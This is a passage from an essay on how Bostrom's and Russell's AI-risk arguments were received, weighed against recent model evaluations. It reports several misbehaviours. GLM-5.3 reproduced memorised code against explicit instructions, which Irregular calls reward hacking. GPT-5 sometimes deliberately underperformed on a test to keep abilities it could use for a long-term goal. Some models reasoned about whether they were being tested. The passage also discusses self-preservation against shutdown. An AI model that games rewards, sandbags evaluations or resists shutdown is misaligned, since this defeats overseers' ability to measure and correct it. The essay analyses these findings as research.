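Researchers can now test parts of the old arguments on models that people use. In October 2026 Irregular, a company that studies AI and security, published tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how Irregular asked the model to find weaknesses deliberately inserted into published code. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, but this broke no rule. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told the model not to output remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers.

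Irregular interprets this as reward hacking. If that is right, the behaviour supports Russell's claim that a machine will pursue the objective it has and neglect whatever the objective leaves out. A developer who rewards correct answers without checking how the model got them would be training it to ignore the rule. But the tests do not show that such training caused GLM-5.3's behaviour. A model might also break the rule because it can't reliably tell remembered code from code it has just written. The tests also do not settle Russell's more important claim, that such behaviour becomes catastrophic as machines become more capable.

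A test of GPT-5 comes closer to Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their ability to achieve their goals. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on a test to prevent the removal of abilities it could use to achieve a long-term goal. GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than o3, an earlier model.

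Apollo also found that deception depended significantly on what the model was told about its goals, such as that it had only one. This supports the conditional part of Bostrom's argument, that if a capable system has a strong long-term goal, it may protect its abilities in order to achieve it. The finding doesn't show whether ordinary training would give a system such a goal without instructions to pursue one. Gallow and Thorstad could accept the result without changing their minds about how likely a catastrophe is.

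Imitation is a rival explanation for some of this behaviour. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Bengio says that one way models acquire unwanted goals is by imitating people, who do not want to die. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by giving a model a task that it can complete only if someone shuts it down. A model that protects itself only as a means to its goal should allow the shutdown, whereas one that imitates human self-preservation might still resist.

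*Superintelligence* also argues that good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of good goals, because a system might recognise the test. OpenAI has observed models reasoning about whether they are in a test or in training, and about what behaviour would earn a reward. The reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in a test. This confirms that the problem Bostrom described occurs in practice. He imagined a system with bad goals that behaves well to pass. A model can also recognise a safety test, wrongly conclude that it rewards obedience, and follow a dangerous instruction it should have refused, so bad behaviour in a test may also be weak evidence of bad goals.

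### Being known, accepted and built on

*Superintelligence* did more than any journal article to make researchers aware of the arguments. Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell argued about it by name, and Amodei and colleagues cited it, though they wanted to discuss accidents differently. The book was not the only cause, since Musk and Hawking also attracted much attention, but a 2012 article in *Minds and Machines* could hardly have started the same public dispute.

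Researchers' reasons for accepting the arguments are harder to separate. Bengio's testimony is the best evidence that a book contributed, but he became worried only after ChatGPT convinced him that the danger might be close. Russell's book, the influence of colleagues and progress in AI could each explain why more researchers agreed with Russell in 2022 than in 2016. The recent alignment experiments came too late to explain that change, though they could still persuade sceptics like Etzioni, who asked for evidence. Bengio and Hinton were impressed by how capable the models had become, and neither says that an alignment experiment changed his mind.

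Researchers built on the arguments mostly after someone had turned them into technical problems. Russell and his colleagues did this with assistance games, and Amodei and colleagues with examples about cleaning robots and vases and with measures of influence. Whether machine learning researchers built on a text depended less on where it appeared than on whether it gave them something to work on. *Concrete Problems* was not peer reviewed, but it suggested experiments for each of its five problems.
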